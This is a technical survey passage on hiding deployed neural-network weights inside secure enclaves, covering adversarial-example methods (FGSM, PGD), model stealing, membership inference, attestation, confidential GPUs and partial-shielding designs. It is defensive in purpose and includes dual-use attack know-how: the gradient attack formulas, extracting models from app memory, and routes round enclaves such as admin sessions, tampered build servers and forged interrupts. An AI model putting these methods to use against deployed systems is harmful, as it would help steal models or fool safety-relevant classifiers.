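# Concealing deployed AI models in secure enclaves to prevent white-box attacks

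## What an attacker gains from a model's weights, and how an enclave withholds them

A company that installs a neural network on a phone, a laptop or a rented server also installs the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. Whoever controls that machine can usually read them. A secure enclave, known in the research literature as a "trusted execution environment" (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read. If the network, or the right part of it, runs inside an enclave, the machine's owner can still use the model but cannot read its weights.

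Developers have two reasons to conceal a model's weights in an enclave. First, weights are expensive to produce, and a competitor who copies them gets the product without paying to develop it. Second, concealment could prevent white-box attacks, in which the attacker can read the model's weights and internal values and can therefore compute gradients. With gradients, an attacker needs little computation to find inputs that fool the model. There is dispute over how much of a model developers must conceal to prevent these attacks, and over whether the hardware can conceal it.

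### From weights to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) gives the example of stickers on a road sign that make a vehicle's vision model misread it. Random specks of the same size would rarely do that, so the attacker has to know which changes matter, and can learn this from the gradient.

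During training, a developer measures the model's error with a loss function, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts the weights so that the loss falls. As Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine explain in *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), an attacker can take the finished model, compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, and shift the input so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

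$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the original input, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each number in the input, such as each color value of a pixel. Each entry gives whether the loss rises or falls as that number increases, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every number by the same small amount $\varepsilon$.

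The sign comes from approximating the loss after a small change $\delta$ as roughly $L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. If no entry of $\delta$ may be larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the loss increases most when every entry moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. That increase equals $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so changes too small to see can together be enough to fool the model. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, so 150,528 numbers can each add a little to the loss.

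FGSM treats the loss as if it were a straight slope. It isn't, so a single long step often overshoots or drifts off course. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is normally smaller than $\varepsilon$. The projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any number that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The attacker starts from $x$ itself or from a random point within the limit. Twenty steps require about twenty times as much computation as FGSM, and the examples are usually much stronger. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Researchers commonly judge a defense by its robust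 accuracy, the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under a given attack.

Both formulas need $\nabla_x L$, and the chain rule of calculus shows what that takes. For a network of $n$ layers in sequence,

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{T} J_2^{T} \cdots J_n^{T}\, \nabla_{\text{out}} L$$

where $\nabla_{\text{out}} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output, and $J_i$ is the table of derivatives of layer $i$'s output with respect to its input. Each $J_i$ depends on that layer's weights and on the values passing through it. Someone who has them all can multiply the product out exactly; someone who lacks even one factor cannot. Queyrut and colleagues add that some devices do part of the attacker's work. A device that is still training its model computes gradients anyway, and its owner may simply read them from memory.

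An attacker usually can't compute gradients from a copied model file as it is. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, note that mobile formats only run a model forward and leave out the backward pass that produces gradients. Researchers have built tools that convert these files into a form that supports the backward pass, so an attacker can overcome this obstacle with some effort. Gradient-based attacks are harder on text than on images because words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small amount.

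Some manipulations succeed without gradients. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) flipped the verdict of one of Apple's text-message filters in 13 of 20 trials by inserting invisible characters, which requires no knowledge of the weights. Concealing the weights deprives attackers of gradients, their best tool, but doesn't prevent cruder attacks like this one.

### What each kind of attacker can see

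A white-box attacker sees the weights, the architecture and every intermediate value, and can compute exact gradients offline for as long as they like. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs.

How much that hinders the attacker depends on what the outputs contain. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can change one color value slightly and estimate one entry of the gradient from the change in the score. Estimating a full gradient this way on VGG-16 takes 150,529 queries. Practical methods change many values at once and need far fewer queries, but give a noisier estimate. Under label-only access, where the model returns its chosen answer without confidence scores, these methods stop working because almost every small change leaves the label the same. The attacker has to search for the places where the label changes and follow that boundary.

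To check whether defenders can realistically assume label-only access, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, examined 24 Android apps, three popular ones for each of eight tasks. All 24 showed the user only the label. That is a small sample of phone apps, and little follows from it for a language model that answers in whole paragraphs.

A black-box attacker can also use a surrogate model, their own copy or imitation of the protected model, on which they can compute gradients. They build adversarial examples on the surrogate and try them on the protected model. The transfer rate is the share of those examples that also fool the protected model. Model stealing means building a surrogate that matches the protected model's behavior, using its answers, its exposed weights or both, so it also gives the attacker gradients. Membership inference is the attempt to determine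 whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from seeing a model's weights. Their model-stealing attack reached 4.24 times the accuracy when the whole model was exposed as when the model ran entirely inside an enclave and returned only labels. For membership inference, the ratio was 1.36. The model-stealing ratio depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Zhang and colleagues capped queries at less than 1% of the size of the training set, and an attacker who could make more would narrow the gap. They estimate that stealing a model usually takes tens of thousands of queries if the attacker sees only its answers, and a negligible number if the weights are readable.

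### Who holds the machine

"The attacker has the weights" can describe four quite different situations, and an enclave does not help equally in all of them.

The most studied case is a phone whose user is the attacker. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for running language models on phones, considers users who jailbreak their devices, removing the manufacturer's restrictions to gain full control. Secrets are also at risk on an honest user's phone. *FlexServe* (2026), another such design, notes that Android's Linux kernel has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. An attacker who breaks into the kernel can read whatever the apps hold in memory.

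The best count of how often apps leave their models readable is now old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) shipped the model with no encryption. The share ranged from 34% to 76% depending on the store, according to Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) in a later survey also titled *SoK*. The other apps protected their models, but an app must decrypt its model before running it, and Sun and colleagues report extracting models from 66% of the protected apps by looking in memory at the right moment. They deliberately used simple tools, so a skilled attacker would presumably have extracted more.

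It is unclear whether app developers have become more careful since then, because the recent evidence covers only Apple's own system software, not third-party apps. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files and found readable weights in 368. The collection includes copies of the same model from different devices, and a stricter version of their test would drop 43 of the 281 raw weight files they found.

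Reading the weights on one's own phone doesn't directly harm anyone else, and Huang and colleagues are right that exposing a model does not by itself make an attack practical. The photos and messages that reach a victim's model normally come from the victim. But in the scenario of Queyrut and colleagues, the attacker searches for adversarial examples on their own copy, then places them where other people's identical copies will encounter them, as with the road sign. Apple ships byte-for-byte identical copies of many of its models on different kinds of device, so an input that fools one copy should fool the others.

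In the second case, a business customer runs a vendor's model. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter. The vendor regards the classifier as its property and may face legal liability if the classifier leaks information about its training data. The customer does not want to send all its email to the vendor. Running the filter on the customer's premises avoids this, but it gives the customer the weights. A spammer could also become a customer and get them the same way.

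A developer who rents servers from a cloud operator loads the weights into memory that the operator's software and staff can reach. The operator also physically possesses the chips, as a phone's user does, but unlike most phone users, it has contracts and a reputation to lose.

The last party is an intruder in the developer's own systems, where the same company owns the machine and the model. The intruder typically gets in over the network and has administrator rights but no physical access, so an attack that involves opening up the chip is unlikely. The procedure for approving enclave code becomes a pressing concern, because an intruder who gets altered code approved can make the enclave release the weights.

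Many of the enclave services now in operation protect the user's data from the operator, which is a different problem from those above. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Private Processing, which summarizes WhatsApp messages while hiding them from the cloud provider and from Meta itself. If the operator of such a service owns the model, the enclave has no secret weights to hide from it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the interests of a program's user, who may want assurance about what the program did, from those of its owner, who may want to hide its inner state from that user. The same hardware can serve both, as in the spam-filter example, where the email stays with the customer and the weights stay in the enclave. Still, a company may announce that it runs its AI in enclaves without having protected the weights from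 the machine's owner.

### How an enclave works

An enclave relies on isolation, memory encryption and attestation. Isolation means that the processor prevents outside software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the enclave's memory. Memory encryption protects data that leaves the processor for the memory chips, so anyone who reads those chips finds ciphertext. Ordinary file encryption stops protecting a model once the app decrypts it for use, whereas an enclave decrypts the weights and computes with them inside the protected area.

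This leaves the vendor with a puzzle, because the enclave sits in a machine that the vendor does not control, and the owner could run a fake one in software. Attestation deals with that. It is a signed hardware report that tells a remote party which code runs in which enclave. Schlögl and Böhme lay out the procedure for Intel's chips:

1. Intel builds a unique private key into each processor, and the vendor has a trustworthy way to obtain the matching public key.
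2. The vendor sends the customer the enclave's program code, which contains no secrets.
3. The customer starts the program in an enclave. The processor creates a fresh pair of keys tied to that code and that chip, and signs a report covering the code and the new public key.
4. The customer forwards the report to the vendor, who checks the signature and confirms that nobody has changed the code.

The vendor releases the secret weights only after this, encrypted so that only this enclave can decrypt them. The customer can then work offline.

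The products differ mainly in how much they enclose. Arm TrustZone, common in phones, divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world that the normal world cannot read. The secure world's memory can be small. Queyrut and colleagues cite limits of 30 MB in some settings, while leading transformer models often exceed 500 MB. Intel SGX protects part of a single program's memory. On the SGX chips of 2020, Schlögl and Böhme could use about 120 MB, enough for 31 million weights at standard precision, but one of the image classifiers they worked with had 41 million.

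Confidential virtual machines enclose a complete guest computer, including its operating system, and can use terabytes of memory. Intel's TDX blocks the cloud operator's management software from accessing the guest's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with its own key and adds checks to guard against the operator's software altering or rearranging that memory. Some recent graphics processors extend similar protection to their own memory.

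All of these products have significant limits. The processor runs whatever code it has attested, including any mistakes, and the owner can always switch the machine off. An enclave loses its contents when the power goes off, so it must store lasting records outside, where the owner may replace them with an older version unless the designer has guarded against it. Side channels, such as timing or the pattern of memory addresses that a program touches, can reveal what the encryption hides, and physical tampering is a separate threat. Zhang, Queyrut, Schlögl and their respective colleagues all exclude side channels and assume that the enclave is secure, so their results on how well a design protects a model depend on that assumption.

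The enclave also does not restrict access to the model's answers. A vendor whose model runs on its own servers can count queries, charge for them, and cut off a customer who sends suspiciously many. When the model runs in an enclave on the customer's machine, the vendor loses that control by default. Schlögl and Böhme mention ways to restore metering, such as counters that the customer cannot turn back, but they leave them out of their design. Without such a measure, an attacker with the machine can make unlimited black-box queries to the model.

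### The shared goal

Nearly all enclave designs for protecting a model aim to reduce a white-box attacker to a black-box one. Zhang and colleagues treat a model that runs entirely inside an enclave and returns only labels as the upper bound on the protection such designs can provide, and they do not try to stop what leaks through the labels. Queyrut and colleagues hide only the part of the gradient calculation nearest the input, and they acknowledge that their method offers no protection against an attacker who had only black-box access to begin with.

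Research on this goal focuses heavily on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on users' devices. About a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial examples, but the review matched no defense paper to them. Half of the defense papers addressed theft of intellectual property. The gap is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest, since the review excluded training on users' devices, the setting for which Queyrut and colleagues built their defense. Still, most designs come with evidence about stolen copies, so readers often have to work out what those results imply for adversarial examples.

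The upper bound also provides a measure for partial shielding, in which some of a model's layers (the shielded layers) run in an enclave and the rest (the exposed layers) run on ordinary hardware, where an attacker can read them. A partial design succeeds to the extent that an attacker with the exposed layers does no better than one with only the labels.

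## The case for concealing the whole model

Running every layer of the model inside the enclave is the most direct way to deny an attacker gradients. A developer who leaves some layers exposed has to judge which weights are safe to reveal, and a later attack may prove that judgment wrong. Concealing all the weights avoids the need for that judgment. The attacker then has none of the factors in the chain-rule product for the gradient and can only send queries.

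*TZ-LLM* uses this reasoning against earlier designs that conceal only part of the model. Some disguise the weights they leave outside the enclave, but an attacker can weaken the disguise using a public base model (the openly available model from which the protected one was fine-tuned, or one close to it). Another design exposes only weights that carry no private information, but the developer has to modify the model to separate those weights, and part of the model is still exposed.

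Full concealment also hides more than the weights. *TZ-LLM* keeps intermediate results in protected memory because they could help someone steal the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and the AI developer Anthropic, describes a design that also hides the model's architecture. In this design, the enclave program loads and runs whatever weights it receives, so one program can serve many models and nobody has to analyze or retrain each one.

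Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, would in principle make the enclave unnecessary, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of today's size. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the enclave limits this to one place.

The main obstacle has been speed, because earlier whole-model designs ran only on the CPU. On the development board used for *TZ-LLM*, the CPU took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt for an 8-billion-parameter language model. The board's neural processing unit (NPU), a circuit built for such calculations, processed the prompt 12.5 times faster. Concealing the whole model is therefore practical for large models only if the enclave can include an accelerator such as the NPU.

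### From encrypted file to running model

The weights must also be unreadable before they reach the enclave, so designers keep them encrypted. A server called a key broker releases the key only after attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how Intel's and NVIDIA's chips supply the evidence. A launch on a rented server follows the same logic as Schlögl and Böhme's procedure, with a GPU added:

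1. The model's owner encrypts the weights. The encrypted file can sit in ordinary cloud storage, because it is useless without the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine. As it boots, the hardware records measurements, which are hashes (short fingerprints) of the firmware, the operating system and other software. The encrypted weights arrive, but the enclave can't read them yet.
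3. The program in the enclave creates a fresh pair of keys and asks the broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
4. The CPU and the GPU produce signed attestation reports. On Intel's TDX, a separate signing enclave signs the CPU's report with a key that Intel has certified. An NVIDIA Hopper GPU derives a signing key at startup and vouches for it with an identity key built into the chip.
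5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to Intel and NVIDIA, that neither company has revoked the certificates, that the reports answer this particular challenge, and that the measurements match approved values. For the GPU, NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version of the driver and firmware.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the program's fresh public key, so that only that program can open it. The enclave then decrypts the weights inside its own memory.

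Each check blocks a specific attack. The challenge prevents the server's owner from replaying an old genuine report from another machine. The measurements reveal whether a genuine enclave is running altered code, such as a loader that copies the weights out. Revocation excludes chips whose keys are known to have leaked. The reports must also cover the program's public key, or the server's owner could attach a different public key to a genuine report and receive the decryption key.

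The broker's location matters as much as its checks, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. The most convenient is the cloud provider's key service. But an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can edit the access policy, grant themselves the key and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. Running the broker on the owner's machine avoids this, but the owner has to build it, connect it securely over an outside network and make sure it checks reports correctly. The broker can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. This is hard to build on some current enclaves, which have no permanent storage for a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the broker offline until an enclave needs the weights.

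### What a confidential GPU adds

A GPU is a separate chip with its own memory. Encrypting the CPU's memory doesn't protect the weights if they cross to the GPU unencrypted, or if the server's owner can read them out of the GPU with debugging tools. A confidential GPU extends the enclave's protection to its own memory and its links to the CPU and other GPUs.

On NVIDIA's chips, the CPU enclave and the GPU first agree on a shared key. The enclave encrypts the weights and places them in a buffer that the rest of the machine can read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on cards, and decrypts it on arrival. Commands to the GPU also travel over an encrypted channel. The GPU also restricts measurements that could leak information. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*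 that NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped tracing GPU activity in confidential mode and that the GPU's fine-grained timers became unreliable, both by design.

Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation handle the PCIe link in much the same way, but they have a documented difference in traffic between GPUs. Schambach and colleagues, who tested a single Hopper H200 card, describe isolated GPU memory and an encrypted link to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid used eight Blackwell B200 GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and there the encryption also covers NVLink. This matters for large models because a model that doesn't fit on one GPU has to be split across several, which then exchange intermediate results at every step. Someone who could read those exchanges would see part of what a white-box attacker sees.

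Published accounts differ on whether the weights in the GPU's memory are encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that they are. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which unencrypted weights exist only in the accelerator's private memory, where isolation protects them. The difference would matter to an attacker who can physically tap that memory. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works without testing it, and measured a 1–3% loss of inference throughput on a well-configured system.

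Some accelerators have no such features, but a designer can still attach one to a CPU enclave and allow only that enclave to access it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted.

### Whole-model designs for phones

Two recent phone designs take this approach, both with prototypes on Rockchip 3588-series chips. They control which software and devices can reach the NPU and the memory it uses. They don't encrypt the traffic between the NPU and the CPU, because both sit on the same chip.

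*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses Android's protected hypervisor to run the model in a protected virtual machine, which serves as the enclave, instead of in TrustZone's secure world. A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and decides what memory each may use. In the protected version, a small trusted part has more privilege than the phone's operating system. When the enclave needs the NPU, the trusted part gives it sole access to the NPU's controls. It also configures the hardware that controls devices' access to memory, so that the NPU is the only device that can read the enclave's memory. Before ordinary apps can use the NPU again, the hypervisor resets it to clear leftover data.

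TrustZone's secure world runs specialized operating systems that can't use the chip maker's closed NPU software. Virtualization solves this problem. In ASGARD, the enclave runs its own copy of Linux, so the NPU driver works unmodified. But the model's secrecy then also depends on that copy of Linux. To limit the extra code, Moon and colleagues removed everything the model didn't need, which reduced the enclave's image to 17.4 MB. They also added only about 2,000 lines to the trusted hypervisor for the main new component.

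ASGARD delivers the model to a phone much as a server launch does. The enclave starts only if the platform is genuine, the phone is locked to its manufacturer's software, and the model's provider has signed the enclave's code. The provider then authenticates the enclave and sends it the model over an encrypted channel. Before shutting down, the enclave encrypts the model with a key that only the enclave can obtain and stores the encrypted model on the phone, so later starts don't need the provider. Once the model is running, the enclave returns only its predicted labels. On a small image classifier, ASGARD added about 2% to the running time.

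The phone's operating system still handles the NPU's interrupts, the signals the NPU sends when it needs the CPU to respond. An attacker could time these signals to learn something about the model's architecture. Moon and colleagues also consider an attacker who sends false interrupts so that the enclave moves on with unfinished results. If those results happened to be all ones, a layer that multiplies them by its weights would pass the raw weights to the next layer. The researchers think extracting the full model this way would be difficult because the network has many layers and some discard information. They suggest that the hypervisor could check whether interrupts are genuine.

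The largest models they tested were much smaller than a language model. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight takes 8 GB, and phones have at most about 24 GB of memory. Permanently reserving that much protected memory would leave too little for other apps, while loading the model on demand delayed the first word by 11.6 seconds in a naive version. *TZ-LLM* shortens the delay by using the fixed order in which a language model runs its layers. While the processor works on one layer, the system sets aside memory for later ones, reads their encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, so the protected area grows at its end as layers arrive and shrinks from the same end afterwards. If memory allows, the early layers stay loaded so that the next prompt can start at once.

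The system decrypts layers as they are needed, but by the end of the first pass the whole model is decrypted in memory protected by TrustZone's isolation. This includes every part of a mixture-of-experts model, even though such a model uses only some of its parts for each word.

*TZ-LLM* also keeps most of the NPU's driver, which has about 60,000 lines of code, out of the secure world. The ordinary operating system still handles scheduling and power management, and about 1,000 lines in the secure world launch the protected jobs. This small driver locks the NPU's controls, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. Otherwise, an ordinary job still running on the NPU could read the weights. The small driver also numbers its jobs so that the operating system can't repeat or reorder them.

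Both designs defend against a user who has jailbroken the phone, but not against one who taps its memory chips. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and the hypervisor that ASGARD extends guards only against hostile software. Moon and colleagues expect Arm's planned Confidential Compute Architecture to close this gap because it encrypts an enclave's memory.

### Deployed systems and proposals

Hardware that can conceal a whole model is already on sale, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer confidential computing in their clouds. Public documents about using confidential computing to keep weights secret mostly describe recommendations, prototypes and specifications.

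The most cited recommendation comes from the research institute RAND. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize it, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models that would be dangerous if stolen, and should withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber institutions to the most capable states. For both levels, RAND strongly recommends enclaves where they are available, on three conditions. The enclave must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must originate in the enclave and stay there, and the code inside must be fixed in advance, audited and signed. The current phone designs would fail the first condition.

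Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) is the clearest statement on the subject from a developer of frontier models. It describes a small trusted loader that runs in its own virtual machine, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. Most of the inference software stays outside the loader, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, and the signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic said it was working on such a system but called the post a sketch of early research. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with accelerators were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor. That version would protect the weights from an intruder in Anthropic's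 own systems, but Anthropic would still have to trust the cloud operator.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) addresses the same top level of security by proposing purpose-built facilities that strictly separate their systems, use data diodes (links that carry data in only one direction) and rely on mathematically verified protocols. RAND's summary doesn't mention enclaves. It says operators could build such facilities with proven technology, but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. Limited connectivity and fixed software make the facilities unsuitable for general use, so RAND suggests them for national security and emergency response.

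Hardware and software vendors are promoting a more commercial use, in which a developer's private model runs on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out a blueprint in which a key broker releases the model's key after checking both the CPU and the GPU. Red Hat writes in *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* that it and the firm Tinfoil are investigating how to keep a private language model secret on outside infrastructure.

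The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026, would standardize the release of the key. The model's developer signs a set of conditions, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets them, and the developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so passing them shows that the protocol's logic works but provides no evidence about the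 hardware.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that weight protection could spread along with services that protect users' privacy. If a provider decrypts its weights only inside the boundary that hides users' questions, a thief has to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read the questions. Protecting users' privacy doesn't require this, so the provider would have to choose to encrypt its weights this way.

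None of these documents reports a production service that hides a model's weights from the machine's owner. A company could run one without announcing it, but anyone assessing the approach today has to rely on prototypes and vendors' claims.

### What a perfect enclave would leave open

Even if the hardware works exactly as intended, the model still has to answer queries, so black-box attacks remain possible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also require defenses against extracting the model from the deployed system, but attestation and encryption don't provide them.

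The hardware also cannot prevent bugs in the enclave's own software, which NVIDIA lists as outside its blueprint's coverage. Administrative tools can also give someone access to the enclave, and Schambach and colleagues give an example from Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. A Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. Memory encryption does not stop this because the session runs inside the virtual machine. ENCLAVEX addresses this by attesting the application separately, releasing the key only to it, and disabling the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

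Auditing the source code helps only if the compiled program matches it. An attacker who controls the build server can insert code that leaks the weights, and the enclave will still attest the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that anyone can reproduce exactly, so that the model's owner and the cloud provider can each compile the program and compare the results. They also recommend leaving out as much third-party code as possible.

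Finally, an enclave doesn't stop anyone who is authorized to obtain the key, or who can pass as authorized. Pogorelec notes that the Weight Custody Manifest cannot distinguish a legitimate signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip. The model's owner also usually has a readable copy of the weights left over from training, and perhaps backups, and an attacker who steals one of these bypasses the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one is ready, or training inside an enclave from the start so that even the owner never holds readable weights. Anthropic is also considering letting outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers, because whoever runs the key server decides which environments to trust.

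## The case for concealing only selected layers

On most phones the enclave is too small to hold the whole model, and it can't use the chips that run models quickly. In *DarkneTZ*, Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) ran image classifiers as large as 159 MB on a development board comparable to a phone, with about 16 MB of secure memory. On another board, with 5 MB of secure memory, the output layer of a classifier with 1,000 categories alone took up 4 MB. Enclaves are also slow. In *Serdab*, Elgamal and Nahrstedt (2020) needed up to 7.2 seconds to classify one video frame inside an Intel SGX enclave.

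TZ-LLM and ASGARD get around both limits, but they are prototypes. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still treats scarce secure memory as the main bottleneck on personal devices, and notes that most of the newer enclaves with more memory are for cloud servers.

Partial shielding is a compromise that hides only the layers designers think most revealing, so that a GPU can speed up the rest. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers proposed four rules for choosing those layers. They had different attacks in mind, so evidence that a rule stops one attack may not show that it stops another.

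### The last layers

DarkneTZ keeps the last layers of the network in the enclave, mainly to defend against membership inference. Mo and colleagues base this choice on earlier research into what different layers learn. Layers near the input learn general features, such as colors, that are useful for almost any image task. Layers near the output learn details specific to the task, such as whose face is in a photo, so they should hold more traces of individual training examples.

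The phone's ordinary system computes the early layers and passes the result to the enclave through shared memory. The enclave computes the remaining layers and returns the prediction. The designer can choose where to split the model, but Mo and colleagues found that shielding only the last layer, including the step that turns its output into confidence scores, was enough for their purpose.

They tested this against an attacker who could read the values and gradients in every exposed layer and used them to train a program to recognize training images. They measured the attack's precision, which is how often an image it labeled as a training image really was one. Random guessing would score 50%. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, precision against three classifiers was between 72% and 88% without protection and about 51% with the last layer hidden. Hiding the first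 layers instead made little difference.

The classifiers were easy to attack because they had memorized much of their training data. One of them, AlexNet, correctly classified 97% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. On a second image set, which the models had memorized less, the attack reached only 54–57% even without protection, so the enclave had little to prevent.

In another test, Mo and colleagues left the other layers readable and used the enclave only to control the model's outputs. Precision again fell to about 50%, which suggests that the protection comes mostly from withholding the raw outputs and the loss, and that hiding the last layer's weights may add little.

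Mo and colleagues did not test adversarial examples, so these results are not evidence about them. An attacker who wants to fool the model needs the gradient with respect to the input, not knowledge of who was in the training data, and DarkneTZ's recommended setting exposes every weight except those in the last layer.

### The first layers

Serdab keeps the network's first layers in the enclave, because Elgamal and Nahrstedt wanted to protect the user's images, not the model. In their example, a homeowner sends security-camera video to a cloud provider that runs intruder-detection software. The provider can see whatever leaves the enclave, so the enclave has to process each frame until its contents are unrecognizable.

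The first layers of an image classifier detect simple features such as edges, and their output still looks like the original photo. The image then shrinks as it passes through convolution layers, which slide small grids of weights across it, and pooling layers, which merge neighboring values. Elgamal and Nahrstedt tried several measures of how much a layer's output resembles the original and concluded that resolution mattered most. Under their rule, the data can leave the enclave once each image in a layer's output is smaller than 20 by 20 pixels.

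This threshold is based on a study in which ten people tried to name the objects in 25 outputs from different layers. The participants were always right at resolutions above 110 by 110 pixels. Their accuracy was slightly lower at around 30 by 30 and dropped sharply below 20 by 20.

The number of shielded layers therefore depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues used the first four layers when they compared Serdab with other designs. AlexNet and ResNet reach the threshold in less than half of their total running time, and moving the rest to a GPU made them 2.5 to 3.1 times faster than running entirely in one enclave. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet gained much less because they reach the threshold only after about 80% of their running time. Some networks that outline objects in images don't shrink the image this way, so Elgamal and Nahrstedt suggest splitting the whole model across several enclaves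 for these.

Software might be able to reconstruct the original image from intermediate outputs that a person can't recognize. Elgamal and Nahrstedt reply that the software would need either the hidden weights or many pairs of original images and intermediate outputs, and that the user can block outsiders from querying the enclave. This is a reasonable answer when the attacker is a cloud provider, but it fails when the attacker owns the phone, because the owner can submit any image and record what comes out of the enclave.

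Serdab's evidence doesn't show that hiding the first layers protects a model, although later comparisons treat Serdab as a defense against theft. Queyrut and colleagues use a separate argument in their design, Pelta, that these layers matter for adversarial examples.

### The largest weights

Magnitude, a 2022 design by Jiahui Hou and colleagues, is meant to keep a vendor's model private on devices the vendor doesn't control. It selects individual weights in every layer to shield. According to Zhang and colleagues, its recommended setting shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU layers, which replace negative values with zero and have no weights.

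The idea is presumably that large weights matter most to the model's answers. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so a weight close to zero usually has little effect. But hiding a large weight achieves very little if the public base model has nearly the same weight in the same place.

The rule worked in Magnitude's own experiments, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the attackers in those experiments did not start from a public base model. They make the same criticism of DarkneTZ. An attacker with a public base model can fill the gaps in every layer with the corresponding public weights and then use queries to improve the result, instead of having to learn the missing weights from scratch.

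### Random layers and a hidden scalar

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *SOTER*, wanted to keep all the weights secret while still running most of the model on a GPU, and to detect whether the machine's owner had tampered with the calculation. SOTER keeps about 20% of the eligible operations in the enclave, chosen at random rather than by how revealing they are, and disguises the weights of the others before sending them to the GPU.

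The disguise relies on a property of many common operations. If $F$ is a convolution, for example, then

$$F(X) = \mu^{-1} F(\mu X)$$

where $X$ is the input and $\mu$ is a secret number, or scalar. Multiplying all of a convolution's weights by $\mu$ has the same effect as multiplying its input by $\mu$. The enclave can therefore send scaled weights to the GPU and divide the result by $\mu$ when it comes back. Pooling and ReLU have the same property if $\mu$ is positive. Convolutions account for 93.5% of the computation in VGG-19, a common image classifier, so most of the work can take place outside the enclave.

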